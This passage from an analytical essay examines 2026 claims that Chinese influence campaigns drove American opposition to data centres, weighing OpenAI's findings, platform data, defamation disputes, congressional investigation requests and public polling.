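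OpenAI has an interest in this dispute. It needs data centres, it had asked the government to help build them, and one of the campaigns targeted the company. Outsiders can't see the users' prompts, so they have to trust OpenAI's account of who wrote them. But its interest doesn't make the findings false. A company trying to discredit its opponents would have preferred to report that the campaign had worked.

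Other evidence fits OpenAI's account. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in 2022 covert Chinese accounts posed as Texans to oppose plants for processing rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons. In August 2026, X said it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, roughly 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy. X's owner, Elon Musk, also needs data centres, but even by X's count the share was 0.1 per cent, which hardly suggests that the subject was a Chinese priority.

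Graphika, a social media analysis company that had followed opposition to data centres for a year, told WIRED that Americans were leading the online conversation (*China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*). It had found no large foreign campaign, with two possible exceptions. One was a network of AI-generated characters that sometimes mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may exist only to make money.

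These findings are also irrelevant to whether data centres raise electricity prices. On the day OpenAI published its findings, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence, but he accepted in the same letter that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs.

### From social media posts to foreign money

Industry groups were already blaming China. Several told Axios in early June that they had tracked a barrage of posts against data centres, though they couldn't say how many came from China or its proxies. The examples Axios printed seem weak evidence of Chinese involvement, since they came from accounts in South Asia, Africa, Poland and Bangladesh. Two of them repeated or embellished news reports.

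Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor, was backing Stratos, a proposed 40,000-acre data centre site in Utah, when he claimed that two local organisations were "cells" working for the Chinese government. One of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, said he had also spoken of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR report, found that the group's revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, roughly what it had been for a decade.

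Fox News and a Utah senator later apologised for linking the project's opponents to China (KSL, *'Oops': Utah senator, Fox News apologize for linking data center foes to China*). The organisations sued O'Leary and Fox for defamation. In September, O'Leary argued that no reasonable viewer would have taken his claims of Chinese influence as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary argues no 'reasonable viewer' took his Chinese influence claims as fact*). By then he had agreed to shrink the project to half its original size, according to Fortune, or to a quarter, according to NPR.

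The American Energy Institute found that 12 American organisations opposing data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. But in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) points out that these donors were mainly wealthy people and foundations in Switzerland, Britain and Denmark. He accepts that a billionaire sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party funds some fringe left-wing groups, which have helped stop data centres in one or two places.

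That leaves most of the opposition unexplained. The Washington Examiner's *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* cites a count of at least 142 activist groups in 24 states and treats the projects they blocked or delayed as proof that foreign influence works. This assumes that foreigners were behind the groups, which is what the article needs to show.

The accusation spread in Washington despite thin evidence. In July Representative Lance Gooden (2026) and other House members asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups involved in AI advocacy. Nomani and Mizell (2026) report in *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* that in September two Republican committee chairmen urged the tax authorities to examine nonprofits. The Justice Department also warned that month that people who further a foreign power's goals in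 public activities may have to notify the government. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, thinks the warning was aimed at opponents of AI, but the warning named no particular protests.

Even an investigation that found nothing could be expensive for a group with $200,000 a year. In the earlier fights, companies and their allies mostly said a policy would help China. This accusation instead puts the policy's supporters under suspicion, and they may have to defend their funding before anyone discusses their electricity bills.

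### The attacks on Sanders's panel

Sanders became a target in April 2026, when he hosted a discussion in the Capitol about the "existential threat" of AI and the need for international cooperation. Two of the four speakers were Chinese, according to The Washington Times (2026). Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, advises the State Council. Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, advises China's science ministry. Cotton objected that Tsinghua plays an important part in military-civil fusion.

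Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, the advocacy group that Meta funds, said that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated push against data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it", Transformer reports. OpenAI's later findings partly support his claim about a coordinated push but not his claim about Sanders, since nothing suggests that Sanders had seen the posts or taken his views from them. Meta builds data centres and would have gained if Sanders's bill failed.

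In July, Rosen (2026) used OpenAI's findings against Sanders in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He called China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the debate, but conceded near the end that its campaign seemed to have had little effect. He also accused Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez of giving China "unwitting assistance". That reasonably describes what a national moratorium might do, but Rosen could have made that argument without OpenAI's report.

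He added that the findings made Sanders's efforts look "even more reprehensible". Yet by Rosen's own summary, Sanders's objections to AI concerned democracy, the environment, privacy, human relationships and the survival of humanity, while the Chinese posts about data centres were about electricity prices.

Because of their official positions, neither speaker could easily criticise Beijing in public, and an audience should bear that in mind when the two describe China's approach to safety. But talking to them about AI safety is not the same as helping China stop American data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X after the panel that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. At about the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

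### What Americans told pollsters

Opposition to data centres grew quickly. Masley cites polls of registered voters by Heatmap, a climate news site. In August 2025, voters were evenly split on having a data centre built near them, but by May 2026 only 21 per cent were in favour and 71 per cent were against. Gallup also found 71 per cent opposed to construction in their communities that May. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, opposition to local data centres rose from 49 per cent in February and March to 61 per cent in early August. In contrast, a Harvard and MIT poll that Axios cited in June found 40 per cent in favour and 32 per cent against. Axios gave neither the full questions nor the sample sizes, so the difference is hard to explain.

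In an August YouGov poll reported by Walker, 24 per cent of Americans said new data centres were good for the country and 47 per cent said they were bad. Among Republicans, 33 per cent called them bad, compared with 60 per cent of Democrats. Trump blamed Democrats for the backlash, but Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, reports a September poll in which 47 per cent of Republicans opposed data centres.

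A Chinese campaign that hardly anyone noticed can't explain changes of this size. The polls are weaker evidence on whether Americans accept the race with China as a reason for faster building or lighter rules, because they asked about data centres. Someone can want America to win and still not want a data centre next door. YouGov came closer by asking whether building more data centres was good for the country, since beating China would be a national benefit. Only about a quarter of people thought it was. Opposition also kept rising while Trump and Burgum were invoking China, though it might have risen faster if they hadn't. A better test of whether the argument persuades anyone would be to ask half of a sample about data centres alone and the other half about data centres "to compete with China".
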